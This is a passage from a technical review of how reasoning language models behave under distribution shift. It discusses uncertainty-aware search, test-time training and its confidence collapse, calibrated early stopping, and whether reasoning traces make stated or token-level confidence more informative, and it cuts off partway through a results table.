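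In *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, Song, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe a competition mathematics problem in which the scorer gave 0.85 to a step with a calculation error and 0.76 to a correct alternative, so an ordinary search would have continued from the wrong step. The researchers then scored both steps repeatedly with random parts of the scorer's network switched off (Monte Carlo dropout). A step's scores should vary little if the training data determine how to judge it. The variance was 0.032 for the wrong step and 0.001 for the correct one, or standard deviations of about 0.18 and 0.03. The wrong step's lead of 0.09 was therefore small compared with the uncertainty in its score.

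They also paired two scorers with two models that generated the steps, on 50 problems. When the steps came from a model unlike the source of the scorer's training data, the scores varied more and the search was less accurate.

Such errors add up in a long search. Suppose that an unfamiliar candidate appears at each of $T$ steps with probability $\varepsilon$, that the search then chooses wrongly with probability at least $\rho$, and that each wrong choice lowers the chance of final success by at least $\underline\Delta$. The expected loss is at least

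$$T\,\varepsilon\,\rho\,\underline\Delta.$$

With 20 steps and values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, the loss is 20 percentage points. Song and colleagues prove that the loss can grow more slowly, in proportion to $\varepsilon\sqrt{T\ln T}$, if the search averages over many versions of the scorer and uses more of them at later steps.

The proof assumes that these averages are unbiased, meaning that the versions' errors cancel out. If most versions overrate the same wrong step, averaging more of them only makes the search more likely to choose it. The theoretical method also adds an allowance for uncertainty to each score, but the allowance is the same for every candidate at a given step, so it can't change their ranking. The guarantee therefore depends on the doubtful assumption that the scorer is right on average about unfamiliar steps.

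The practical method, uncertainty-aware tree search, makes more use of the differences between candidates:

1. It scores each candidate seven times with dropout and records the average and the spread.
2. It treats candidates with a large spread as unfamiliar.
3. It scores an unfamiliar candidate again if an optimistic estimate of its value comes close to the best familiar candidate. This can rescue a correct step in unusual wording.
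4. It generates more continuations from candidates with higher averages.

Generating one reasoning step takes about as long as 18 scorings, so the seven initial scorings take roughly 40% as long as a step. Song and colleagues gave all methods the same computing budget and averaged the results over 15 pairings of generator and scorer. The best earlier method solved 13.6% of problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, and 68.8% of MATH-500. Uncertainty-aware search solved 15.9% and 70.6%, respectively. A version in which a small trained network adjusts the thresholds and budgets solved 17.4% of AIME problems and 72.4% of MATH-500, the latter calculated by averaging the individual results.

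The uncertainty estimate mattered most where the steps being scored were probably least like the scorer's training data. Removing it lowered the basic method's accuracy on MATH-500 by 2.1 points when the generator and scorer both came from the Qwen family, and by 6.8 points when a Llama model generated steps for a scorer from a different source. All these tests were in mathematics and involved a shift from one model's way of writing to another's, which may be milder than a shift to a new subject.

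### New parts or only a new combination

The sceptics and the supporters of written reasoning agree that a model does badly when it has never learned a necessary step. They disagree about familiar steps in a new combination. A formula from the appendix of the Mirage paper makes the dispute more precise. Zhao and colleagues model the chance of success on a letter puzzle as

$$\pi=\pi_0\,\rho_a^{N_a}\,\rho_f^{N_f}\,\rho_c^{N_c},$$

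where $\pi_0$ is the chance on familiar puzzles, $N_a$ is the number of letters that are new in their positions, $N_f$ is the number of new operations, and $N_c$ is 1 if the combination is new and 0 otherwise. Each $\rho$ is the factor by which that kind of novelty multiplies the chance of success. The formula assumes that the factors act independently.

The disagreement is mainly about $\rho_c$, which was about 0.0001 in the Mirage experiment. In Atom-Task, models that had never seen a particular operation in a chain solved 76% of nine-step puzzles on average, while a model that had seen all five operations in chains solved 90%. That puts $\rho_c$ at roughly 0.84, although the two training sets also differed in other ways. The value probably varies by model and task, so a developer has to measure it for the task at hand.

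A developer with some labelled examples of the new task can check before deployment whether the model has trouble with individual steps or with combining them. The developer tests each kind of step separately, starting from a correct state, and then tests complete problems. If the model fails on single steps, those steps are unfamiliar, and RICH suggests that training on them will help more than longer reasoning. If it passes on single steps but fails on complete problems, the difficulty may lie in combining the steps.

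Models can score lower on combined tasks than on single steps because errors accumulate, even if they have no trouble combining the steps. Accuracy on combined tasks should therefore be compared with the product of the single-step accuracies. In *CDR-Bench* (2026), models that had to clean up text data by following a recipe averaged 58.8% on single operations and 30.8% on the corresponding combined tasks. Two independent operations, each with a 58.8% chance of success, would both succeed only about 35% of the time.

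*Composition Collapse* (2026) reduces this problem by counting only cases in which a model reliably knew every fact in a chain. Chat and reasoning models still often failed to connect the facts, so lack of knowledge can't explain these failures. They generally failed more on longer chains, though some groups had fewer than 20 cases. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) found that success depends on recognizing that a task is composite and matching the right skill to each part, so the failures may begin before the first step. A developer should therefore also test whether the model chooses the right steps without being given them.

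Without labelled examples from the new task, developers have to rely on less direct signals. Vo and Nguyen (2026), in *Collapse-Aware Regularization for Reliable Reasoning Under Distribution Shift*, examine whether a model's hidden states have become too alike. Their Collapse Risk Criterion, which can be computed from familiar data alone, combines the effective number of independent directions the states use with how closely the states point the same way. Across four reasoning benchmarks and three kinds of model, it tracked errors on harder problems and changed rules better than the usual validation loss or confidence scores did. It can help a developer choose between versions of a model, but it comes with no guarantee. Because it gives the whole model a single score, it also can't show whether a particular question contains an unfamiliar part.

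The spread of scores under dropout applies to individual steps, but it detects unfamiliarity only when that makes the versions of the scorer give different scores. An outdated tax threshold probably would not change the spread, since nothing in the calculation looks unfamiliar.

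## The case for updating parameters at test time

If a model fails on a new task because training never prepared it for one of the steps, writing a longer trace doesn't fix the cause, because the parameters don't change. In Zhao and colleagues' letter puzzles, a small amount of fine-tuning on the missing combination quickly solved the problem. Some researchers conclude that when the inputs shift, something inside the system has to change too, if necessary while it is in use.

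Fine-tuning normally needs correct answers, which are usually missing at test time. Test-time training, which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses an objective that needs no labels. In *Online Reasoning Calibration* (2026), Zhou, Wang and colleagues describe it as two loops. The inner loop updates a small set of parameters on each test input, for instance by training them to reconstruct the input. The outer loop runs beforehand on many training examples and finds starting values that make these quick updates work well.

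A system can update the language model itself or only a small classifier that judges its answers. Updating the language model can correct wrong answers, but it can also damage the model.

### Rewarding a model for being confident

The best-known objective that needs no labels is entropy minimization, which Wang and colleagues proposed for image classifiers in 2021. This method updates a classifier's parameters to make its predictions on the test inputs more certain. *COME* (Zhang, Bian and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to the observation that models tend to be more accurate where they are more confident.

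A case with two possible answers shows the danger. Let $z$ be the difference between their raw scores, so that the first answer has probability $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The entropy $H$ changes with $z$ as

$$\frac{dH}{dz}=-z\,p(1-p).$$

Reducing the entropy therefore always pushes $z$ away from zero. A probability of 0.6 rises towards 1 and a probability of 0.4 falls towards 0, whichever answer is correct. The method can still improve accuracy because all inputs share the same parameters, so an update on clear cases may also help with similar unclear ones. But the objective doesn't prevent the model from becoming certain of its errors.

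Zhang, Bian and colleagues observed this on photographs with heavy artificial snow. Accuracy rose briefly, then fell until the classifier collapsed, assigning extremely high probability to a single class. Its uncertainty estimates also improved briefly before getting worse.

Their remedy, COME, gives the classifier a way to express that it doesn't know. It converts the raw score for each of $K$ classes into an amount of evidence $e_k\ge0$, then calculates

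$$b_k=\frac{e_k}{S},\qquad u=\frac{K}{S},\qquad S=K+\sum_k e_k.$$

Here $b_k$ is the belief in class $k$ and $u$ is the remaining uncertainty. The beliefs and $u$ sum to 1. With three classes and evidence of 6, 1 and 0, the beliefs are 0.6, 0.1 and 0, and $u$ is 0.3. With a tenth of that evidence, $u$ is 0.81. COME minimizes the entropy of the beliefs and $u$ together, so in the second case the classifier can lower the entropy by increasing $u$.

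COME also keeps the overall size of the raw scores fixed during each update, which keeps $u$ close to its value before adaptation. An input that started with little evidence therefore can't end up with a near-certain prediction. In tests on image classifiers, this improved accuracy by up to 34.5% over earlier methods. However, the safeguard depends on the original classifier's uncertainty, so COME can't detect when the classifier was already confident and wrong about a new kind of input.

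### Treating the majority answer as correct

Test-time reinforcement learning applies a similar idea to language models. The model samples several responses to each unlabelled question, and training rewards those that agree with the most common answer. In *CoRE* (2026), training on majority votes raised accuracy by an average of 20.4 percentage points across 42 pairings of model and benchmark.

The effect on confidence resembles that of entropy minimization. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyse a version of the training with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the current model. If the majority answer has probability $p$ and training fully optimizes the reward, the new probability is

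$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}.$$

Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 30% of the time and other answers the rest of the time. With $\beta=1$, the wrong answer rises to 64% after one round and 93% after three, while the right answer drops to 3.5%. Real updates produce only part of this shift, but He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's probability still converges to 1 if every update increases it and the majority answer stays the same. Self-consistency confidence in the wrong answer would then be close to 1, up from 40% before the updates.

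Drawing more samples has limited benefit. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes an unlucky vote, in which the most common sampled answer differs from the model's most probable answer, from a vote in which the most probable answer is wrong. A larger sample makes only the unlucky vote less likely. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty, so the signal is worst on the problems where a model most needs improvement.

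When He and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model on about 17,000 mathematics problems, rewarding answers that matched the majority vote at first worked as well as rewarding correct answers. Later, the model's answers agreed with each other more and more while its accuracy fell. Tuning only delayed this collapse, to about 1,000 steps at best. They also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, with a reward based on entropy instead of votes. In 22 cases, the model became more confident in its initial answer, whether it was right or wrong.

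Small test sets were safer. Training on 40 competition problems improved accuracy on those problems and on a second competition, with no collapse. He and colleagues then chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. Accuracy on other problems still improved, which they attribute to the small overall change in the model. But after 100 steps the majority answer was wrong on all 32, while agreement kept rising. The accuracy figures understate the problem for anyone who uses agreement to measure confidence.

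The model's stated confidence can avoid this problem if training gives it a better target than the majority vote. In *TTCL*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) reward each response for agreeing with the majority, but train its stated confidence to match the share of samples that gave the same answer. They compared this with using the vote for both, which sets the confidence target to 1 for majority answers and 0 for others. The table shows results on AIME 2024 and on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions.

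| Model and dataset | Accuracy, untrained | Accuracy, vote as target | Accuracy, TTCL | ECE, untrained | ECE, vote as target | ECE, TTCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AIME | 20.4% | 26.7% | 28.3% | 0.739 | 0.595 | 0.065 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME | 21.7% | 31.3% | 30.8% | 0.753 | 0.450 | 0.120 |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions | 8.6% | 10.9% | 10.6% | 0.859 | 0.836 | 0.155 |
| Qwen3-8B, factual questions | 9.6% | 15.5% | 14.8% | 0.873 | 0.751 | 0.190 |

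Accuracy was about the same with either target, but on the factual questions, the vote left the models almost as overconfident as before.

TTCL has to keep its targets from rising as the model becomes more unanimous, so it takes them from a record of the original model's answer frequencies. After each pass through the questions, it moves this record only 1% of the way towards the current frequencies. If an answer's share rises from 40% to 93%, one update moves its target from 0.40 to 0.405. The stated confidence therefore still roughly reflects how much the model's answers disagreed before training.

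TTCL also improved calibration after a distribution shift. It reduced the ECE of an 8-billion-parameter model trained with RLCR on mathematics from 0.730 to 0.290 on Natural Questions and from 0.599 to 0.426 on TriviaQA. Zhang, Peng and colleagues prove that their objective differs from the ideal one by at most $2\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the average gap between an answer's frequency and its chance of being right. As with BASC, this gap can't be measured from unlabelled questions. The Qwen3 models also ran with their long reasoning switched off, so these results may not carry over to models that write long traces.

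### Choosing when a trace can stop

A more cautious approach leaves the language model unchanged and updates only a small probe that estimates the model's progress. Zhou and colleagues do this to decide when a reasoning model can stop writing, which saves computation if the answer is already right.

Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, give an example in which Qwen3-32B had to work out someone's age in ten years. They interrupted its trace at several points and asked for an answer. The model gave 99 at the start and after 128 tokens, 112 after 256, 119 after 384, and the correct 109 after 512. It then reasoned for about 550 more tokens without changing its answer. Stopping at 512 tokens would have halved the length of the trace, but stopping at 256 would have given a wrong answer.

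A stopping rule computes a score $s_t$ after each reasoning step and stops once $s_t\ge\lambda$. Learn-then-Test, a general method by Angelopoulos and colleagues, chooses the threshold $\lambda$ using held-out problems with known answers:

1. The user sets a maximum error rate, or risk level, such as $\delta=0.1$. The user also sets the chance, such as $\epsilon=0.05$, that the chosen threshold exceeds it.
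2. The procedure lists candidate thresholds from the strictest to the loosest.
3. It applies each threshold to $n$ held-out problems and counts the errors $k$. The p-value is $P(\mathrm{Binomial}(n,\delta)\le k)$, the chance of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were $\delta$.
4. It moves down the list while the p-value is at most $\epsilon$, stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed.

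The guarantee follows from the fixed order because if any unsafe threshold passes, the first unsafe one on the list must have passed, and the chance of that is at most 5%. With 50 held-out problems, a threshold can cause at most one error and still pass, since the p-value is 0.034 for one error and 0.112 for two. With 1,000 problems, it can cause up to about 84.

Thought Calibration, a 2025 method that Zhou and colleagues use as their baseline, applies this procedure to a probe on the model's hidden states. The probe predicts whether the current answer is correct or, when no labels are available, whether it matches the answer at the end of the full trace. The second version can also stop the reasoning on a problem the model can't solve, since a wrong answer may be as stable as a right one.

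*Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) uses separate thresholds for success and hopelessness, and works with any confidence signal. The upper threshold stops the trace when confidence is high. The lower one, which changes as the trace gets longer, stops it when confidence isn't growing fast enough. The loss for giving up is the fraction of answers from that step onward that would have been right. If the model gives up at step 6 of 10 and the answers at steps 8, 9 and 10 would have been right, the loss is 3/5. Both methods keep the scorer and its thresholds fixed at test time, so a new style of reasoning can make the score misleading.

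### A probe that learns during the trace

Zhou and colleagues' method, ORCA, changes the probe after every step:

1. The system averages the language model's hidden states over the latest step into a list of numbers $\phi_t$.
2. The probe calculates $s_t=\sigma(w\cdot\phi_t+b)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $w$ and $b$ are its current parameters.
3. If $s_t\ge\lambda$, the trace stops and the system returns the current answer.
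4. Otherwise, the probe takes 0, meaning "not yet correct", as its provisional target. It reduces the squared error $s_t^2$ by gradient descent with step size $\eta$:

$$w\leftarrow w-2\eta\,s_t^2(1-s_t)\,\phi_t,\qquad b\leftarrow b-2\eta\,s_t^2(1-s_t).$$

5. The probe returns to its starting values before the next question.

In a two-dimensional example, one update lowers the score of a repeated hidden state far more than that of a new one. The example uses $w=(0.4,0.6)$, $b=0$, $\lambda=0.72$ and a large step size of 0.5. At the first step, $\phi_1=(2,0)$, so the score is $\sigma(0.8)=0.69$ and reasoning continues. The update changes $w$ to about $(0.10,0.60)$ and $b$ to $-0.15$. If the next step has the same hidden state, its score is 0.52. If the hidden state moves to $(0,2)$, the score is 0.74, compared with 0.77 without the update, and the trace stops.

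The probe therefore works partly by detecting change. It learns what unfinished reasoning looks like on the current problem, and its score rises when the hidden state looks different. But the hidden state can also change because the model has started on another wrong approach. To train the probe to distinguish the changes that matter, the outer loop uses 3,000 problems with known answers. It replays the updates along each trace and adjusts the starting values so that scores are low before the first correct answer and high afterwards.

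The provisional target may also be wrong. A step can already contain the correct answer and still score below the threshold, and the update then pushes the score in the wrong direction. Zhou and colleagues use Learn-then-Test to calibrate the whole procedure, including its mistaken updates, without claiming that every step before stopping is incorrect. The probe resets for each problem, so all problems go through the same procedure. If the calibration and test problems are exchangeable, so are the resulting errors, and the guarantee holds.

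This proof doesn't cover a shift to other problems, so only experiments can show whether the updates make the probe more reliable there. Zhou and colleagues trained and calibrated on a mixture of mathematics problems, then tested on new problems from the same mixture and on five other benchmarks. The table shows the share of reasoning steps saved at a risk level of 0.1, with error rates in brackets. The error rates count traces that stopped at a wrong answer, excluding problems that the full trace never solves. In the last column, the probe first uses learned projections to map the hidden state to a shorter vector.

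| Test problems | Fixed probe | ORCA, simple | ORCA, with projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mixture | 38.0% (10.5%) | 47.5% (11.0%) | 41.4% (10.3%) |
| MATH-500 | 24.8% (0.8%) | 63.7% (2.3%) | 67.0% (2.1%) |
| GPQA | 64.3% (27.0%) | 71.5% (30.0%) | 66.5% (21.0%) |
| AIME 2024 | 15.8% (5.0%) | 29.3% (15.0%) | 29.5% (10.0%) |
| AIME 2025 | 13.9% (0%) | 26.5% (5.6%) | 25.8% (0%) |
| AIME 2026 | 14.7% (5.0%) | 19.8% (5.0%) | 13.4% (5.0%) |

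The result on MATH-500 is impressive, but the fixed probe made less than a tenth of the errors it was allowed. Its threshold was much too strict for this dataset, and a looser one would have saved more. On GPQA, both kinds of probe made two to three times as many errors as the 10% target allows, so a user who saw only that target would have been badly misled. Each AIME set has just 30 problems, so those error rates come from a handful of cases.

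It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the updates. A simple probe with ordinary training and no updates saved 23.9% on the original mixture, about half as much as ORCA. But ORCA's savings stayed between 46.1% and 46.3% when the step size changed by a factor of 100. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as robustness. It could also mean that the updates matter little once the outer loop has found good starting values, and their experiments don't include the trained probe with its updates switched off. For a probe with projections and random starting values, updates raised savings from 17.3% to 25.4%, so they have some value on their own.

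DeepSeek-R1 generated all the traces in these experiments, while Qwen2.5-32B and two other models supplied the hidden states. The savings therefore come from deciding where to cut another model's reasoning.

### How far the risk can rise

Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, prove a limit on the damage when a threshold moves to a new domain. Their system withholds an answer if its least expected tokens were too improbable. It chooses the cutoff so that, on average, at most a share $\alpha$ of problems end in a wrong answer that the system submits. Let $F(t)$ be the share of problems with a wrong answer whose improbability score is below $t$. If the cutoff comes from an old domain, then on the new one

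$$\text{expected wrong submissions}\le\alpha+\sup_t\bigl[F_{\text{new}}(t)-F_{\text{old}}(t)\bigr]\le\alpha+d_{TV}.$$

Here $d_{TV}$ is the total variation distance between the two domains' joint distributions of outcomes and scores. Calculating it requires correct answers from the new domain, as does calculating Barber and colleagues' bound on coverage.

In one experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model made so few errors on the calibration problems that the procedure set no cutoff. On Omni-MATH, a harder set, 12.8% of problems then ended in a wrong submission, against a target of 6.5%. Calibrating on 300 labelled Omni-MATH problems reduced this to 5.8%. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the same recalibration cut wrong submissions from 41.8% with no filter to 6.5%, but correct submissions also fell, from 38.8% to 18.0%.

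Dong and colleagues found similar problems with early stopping. They required that stopping early change the answer from right to wrong on at most 5% of all questions. Policies calibrated on one benchmark exceeded this limit on another in 18 of 44 pairs. Recalibrating on the new benchmark brought the rate back under 5% every time.

They also compared learned stopping with the simplest alternative, a fixed budget that cuts off every question after the same number of tokens. Both used Learn-then-Test with the same 5% risk limit. Over 15 combinations of model and task, the fixed budget saved 20.5% of tokens on average and the learned rule saved 22.7%, but the difference varied widely. For Qwen3-32B, the learned rule saved 17.0 percentage points more on GSM8K but 14.3 points less on MMLU-Pro. In 8 of the 15 combinations, which approach was better also depended on the risk limit.

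Their learned rule is a small classifier that takes the model's provisional answers as input, so the comparison doesn't show that a fixed budget would match ORCA. But Zhou and colleagues compare ORCA only with other probes, not with a fixed budget. A developer should test a fixed budget first, since it needs no classifier and interrupts each trace only once.

### Keeping an update only if it helps

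Recalibration needs labelled examples from the new task, which a developer could also use to update the model. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for deciding whether to keep such an update. Its system chooses among fixed options, such as possible destinations for a support ticket, without writing a reasoning trace.

When a labelled batch arrives, the system trains a small set of added parameters on part of it, together with stored examples from earlier tasks. It then compares the old and new versions on held-out questions from the new task, using a sign test on the questions that exactly one version gets right. The system keeps the update only if the new version wins enough of these questions for a p-value below 0.10 and accuracy on the stored examples falls by at most 5 points. For example, 10 wins and 4 losses give a p-value of 0.090, which passes the sign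 test, but 9 wins and 4 losses give 0.133, so the system restores the old parameters.

This rule limits the chance of accepting a useless update, but it can also reject useful ones. With a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, SHIFT-JEV reached 70.5% accuracy and beat all other continual training methods. With a 4-billion-parameter model, it finished 0.4 to 1.4 points behind them because the rule was too conservative. Saeed and colleagues attribute most of the accuracy gains to the training method, particularly the reuse of old examples, and see the rule mainly as a safeguard.

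The system also abstains when a separate risk score exceeds a threshold set with Learn-then-Test. On tasks not used for calibration, the error rate among its answers exceeded the 10% target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests, depending on the model. With a threshold on the highest option probability instead, the error rate exceeded the target in 5 to 15 tests. Because no guarantee covers unseen shifts, the system has to rely on these measured failure rates until the first labelled batch arrives.

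## Does reasoning make confidence more informative or only higher?

Rules for stopping early, abstaining or filtering answers need a confidence score, which a reasoning model usually produces after writing a trace. Two studies seem to disagree about how the trace affects this score. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, found that reasoning models state their confidence more accurately than similar models that don't reason, while Welch and colleagues found that reasoning often makes confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

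The two teams mostly measured confidence in different ways. Yoon and colleagues prompted models to include a confidence estimate in their written output. Welch and colleagues mainly used the probability that a model assigns to the tokens of its answer, and they studied models that process images as well as text.

When reasoning raises accuracy, average confidence should rise with it, by 20 points if accuracy goes from 60% to 80%. But confidence becomes more informative only if it separates right answers from wrong ones better than before. AUROC measures this separation, which ECE can miss.

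### Stated confidence with and without reasoning

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models, each with about 32 billion parameters, with non-reasoning versions from the same model families. They used 1,000 questions from each of six sources: the factual sets TriviaQA and NonambigQA, and the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, two collections of hard multiple-choice questions. Each model worked out an answer, assessed its confidence and chose one of ten labels, from "Almost no chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). The last column of the table averages the published results.

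| Without reasoning | With reasoning | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 | 0.679 → 0.707 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | OR1-Preview | 0.129 → 0.052 | 0.769 → 0.795 | 0.679 → 0.716 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | QwQ | 0.129 → 0.063 | 0.769 → 0.807 | 0.679 → 0.728 |
| GLM-4 | GLM-Z1 | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.675 → 0.777 | 0.656 → 0.689 |
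| EXAONE-3.5 | EXAONE-Deep | 0.130 → 0.104 | 0.749 → 0.763 | 0.649 → 0.686 |
| Qwen3, thinking off | Qwen3, thinking on | 0.207 → 0.063 | 0.650 → 0.807 | 0.617 → 0.728 |

The paper reports that the reasoning model had a better ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons. Its full results contain a fourth exception, on the mathematical part of MMLU-Pro, where R1-Distill-Qwen had a worse ECE than Qwen2.5-Instruct (0.105 against 0.094).

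Yoon and colleagues report identical results for QwQ and Qwen3 with thinking on, to the third decimal on all six datasets, so one set is probably a copying error. This matters because the cleanest comparison comes from Qwen3, which has the same parameters in both modes. Yoon and colleagues also ran a version in which the models chose a confidence label without seeing its percentage range. In that version, Qwen3's results differ from the duplicated ones, and thinking still raised its AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.673 to 0.778.

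Better answers alone don't explain these results, because reasoning hardly changed accuracy on the two factual datasets and lowered it in several cases. Reasoning also didn't make the models sound more certain. Qwen2.5-Instruct gave more than 80% of its TriviaQA answers one of the top two confidence labels, while the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen used a wider range.

Ranking improved much less than calibration, though. Without the doubtful Qwen3 row, average AUROC rose by only 0.03 to 0.05. For R1-Distill-Qwen, even that gain depended on how tokens were chosen. The main experiments always picked the most probable next token, but developers recommend random sampling for such models. With sampling, R1-Distill-Qwen's AUROC was 0.767 on TriviaQA and 0.716 on NonambigQA, slightly below Qwen2.5-Instruct's 0.769 and 0.720, but its ECE was still much better.

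Yoon and colleagues attribute the lower AUROC to the reasoning model's wider range of labels. But splitting a group of tied answers lowers AUROC only if the new order within the group is worse than chance, so a wider range alone can't explain the drop.

### Which parts of the trace help

To see when the improvement happens, Yoon and colleagues cut traces off after each tenth of their length and asked for an answer and a confidence label. On the factual questions, the reasoning models' confidence generally became steadily more accurate as the trace went on, even though their answers changed little. The non-reasoning models showed no such trend, and some models' confidence became less accurate.

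In one example, R1-Distill-Qwen had to name the Athenian reformer who set up the Council of 500. It gave the correct answer, Cleisthenes, at every point. Its confidence rose when it recalled a supporting fact, fell when it considered Pericles and rose again when it ruled him out.

They then edited this model's traces and asked it for a new answer and confidence. They used GPT-4.1 for most of the editing. One version removed hedges such as "I think" and "maybe". Another kept only the text that directly supported the final answer. For a question about which country awards the Order of the Elephant, the second version kept the link to Denmark and dropped passages considering Britain, Canada, Sweden and Norway.

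| Trace | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA | AUROC, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without the final assessment of confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without hedges | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Removing the alternatives hurt calibration most. On TriviaQA, a trace that only argued for the answer left the model slightly worse calibrated than no trace. The explicit assessment of confidence mattered much less, so most of the useful information seems to come from working on the question.

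Removing the hedges made ECE worse but AUROC better. On TriviaQA, the model then almost always stated either 95% or 65%, and its answers were usually right at 95% and usually wrong at 65%. The hedges apparently lowered the model's confidence to a more suitable level without helping to separate right answers from wrong ones. GPT-4.1's own knowledge may also have influenced its edits, which would inflate the AUROC without hedges.

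Models without reasoning training could benefit too. Three examples of this style of reasoning raised GLM-4's AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.631 to 0.796 and lowered its ECE from 0.150 to 0.029. But forcing reasoning models to continue by adding the word "Wait" to a finished trace didn't reliably improve their calibration, which suggests that a trace's content matters more than its length.

### Why the answer's probability rises

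A reasoning trace usually reaches a conclusion before the model writes its answer, so the answer's tokens can have a high probability even when other traces for the same question reach a different conclusion. Suppose a model writes five traces for one question, and three conclude A while two conclude B. Each answer repeats its trace's conclusion, so its tokens might have a probability of 0.99. Someone who sees only one response gets a confidence of 0.99 whether the answer is A or B.

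Averaging over the traces gives a very different number:

$$p(\mathrm A\mid x)=\sum_r p(r\mid x)\,p(\mathrm A\mid x,r)\approx0.6\times0.99+0.4\times0.01\approx0.60.$$

Welch and colleagues call this effect implicit answer conditioning. The model's uncertainty hasn't disappeared, but it now lies in which trace the model happens to write. Entropy makes this precise:

$$H(a\mid x)=I(a;r\mid x)+H(a\mid x,r).$$

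The left side is the total uncertainty about the answer, which is 0.67 in the example (with natural logarithms). The last term is the uncertainty that remains once the trace is known, which is 0.06. The middle term, the mutual information between answer and trace, is 0.62 (the figures don't quite add up because of rounding). Token probability after a trace therefore leaves out more than 90% of the uncertainty. If the model answered directly, the token probability would reflect all of the uncertainty, and the probability of A could be 0.60.

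Agreement between samples can still be used to estimate confidence when a model reasons first, because each sample includes a new trace. In the example, three of the five answers agree, which gives the right estimate of 0.6. That is partly luck, since the standard error is about 0.22 with five samples and 0.15 with ten. But agreement does not reveal a mistake that all the traces share.

Stated confidence falls somewhere in between. It comes from a single trace, but the trace's conclusion doesn't determine it. If the model seriously considers answer B before settling on A, it could state 65% confidence even if the token probability of A is 0.99. This would explain why removing the alternatives from the traces did so much damage in Yoon and colleagues' experiment.

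### Rankings with and without a trace

Welch and colleagues tested four image-reading models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. They also tested Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which was trained to reason without being asked. The four datasets were OK-VQA (questions about pictures that need outside knowledge), MathVista (visual mathematics), MMMU-Pro-Vision (expert-level questions presented as images) and Oxford-IIIT Pet (recognizing breeds of cats and dogs).

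Their main measure, the prediction rejection ratio, shows how quickly errors disappear when a system withholds its least confident answers first. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for a random one and negative for one that is worse than random. The table compares three signals: the probability of the answer's tokens, the model's self-reported confidence and the agreement between ten samples. Each cell lists the results for Qwen3-VL-8B without reasoning, with the instruction to reason, and in its Thinking version, in that order.

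| Dataset | Token probability | Self-reported confidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 0.710 / 0.231 / 0.120 | 0.709 / 0.314 / 0.538 | 0.525 / 0.264 / 0.223 |
| OK-VQA | 0.525 / 0.241 / 0.110 | 0.465 / 0.441 / 0.190 | 0.436 / 0.478 / 0.502 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 0.450 / 0.123 / 0.357 | 0.380 / 0.409 / 0.112 | 0.107 / 0.434 / 0.455 |
| MathVista | 0.432 / 0.219 / 0.011 | 0.473 / 0.557 / 0.291 | 0.345 / 0.684 / 0.767 |

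The other models showed a similar pattern. With the instruction to reason, token probability ranked answers worse in all 16 combinations of model and dataset. Agreement ranked them better in the 12 combinations without Oxford-IIIT Pet but worse in the four with it. Self-reported confidence ranked answers better in six of the 16.

The pet results may occur because a model that misreads a picture reasons from the same misreading every time, but Welch and colleagues didn't test this. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the most useful confidence measure on both Oxford-IIIT Pet and OK-VQA was the token probability without reasoning. This measure needs only one short response, and the instruction to reason lowered accuracy on both datasets. Developers should check whether reasoning is worth using on tasks like these.

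The calibration results are also mixed. Reasoning improved the ECE of agreement in all 16 combinations, and agreement was usually the best calibrated of the three signals once the models reasoned. But in eight of the 16, the best-calibrated signal without reasoning had a lower ECE than the best-calibrated signal with it. This was true for InternVL3-9B on every dataset. On MathVista, its token probability had an ECE of 0.047 without reasoning, while agreement had an ECE of 0.125 with reasoning.

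Reasoning also changes which answers are wrong, which can make comparisons of rankings before and after reasoning misleading. If reasoning corrects the errors that were easiest to spot, the ranking can get worse even though the confidence score works as well as before. This can't explain much of the drop on Oxford-IIIT Pet, where accuracy barely changed (79.3% without reasoning and 76.2% with it).

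### Hiding the answer in the trace

A more direct test keeps the answer fixed and changes the trace. Welch and colleagues took traces from Qwen3-VL-8B that mentioned the final answer, masked every mention, and recalculated the probability of the same answer. As a control, they masked an equal number of random tokens. The table gives the prediction rejection ratio for token probability.

| What precedes the answer | OK-VQA | MathVista |
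|---|---|---|
| No trace (the model answers directly) | 0.498 | 0.522 |
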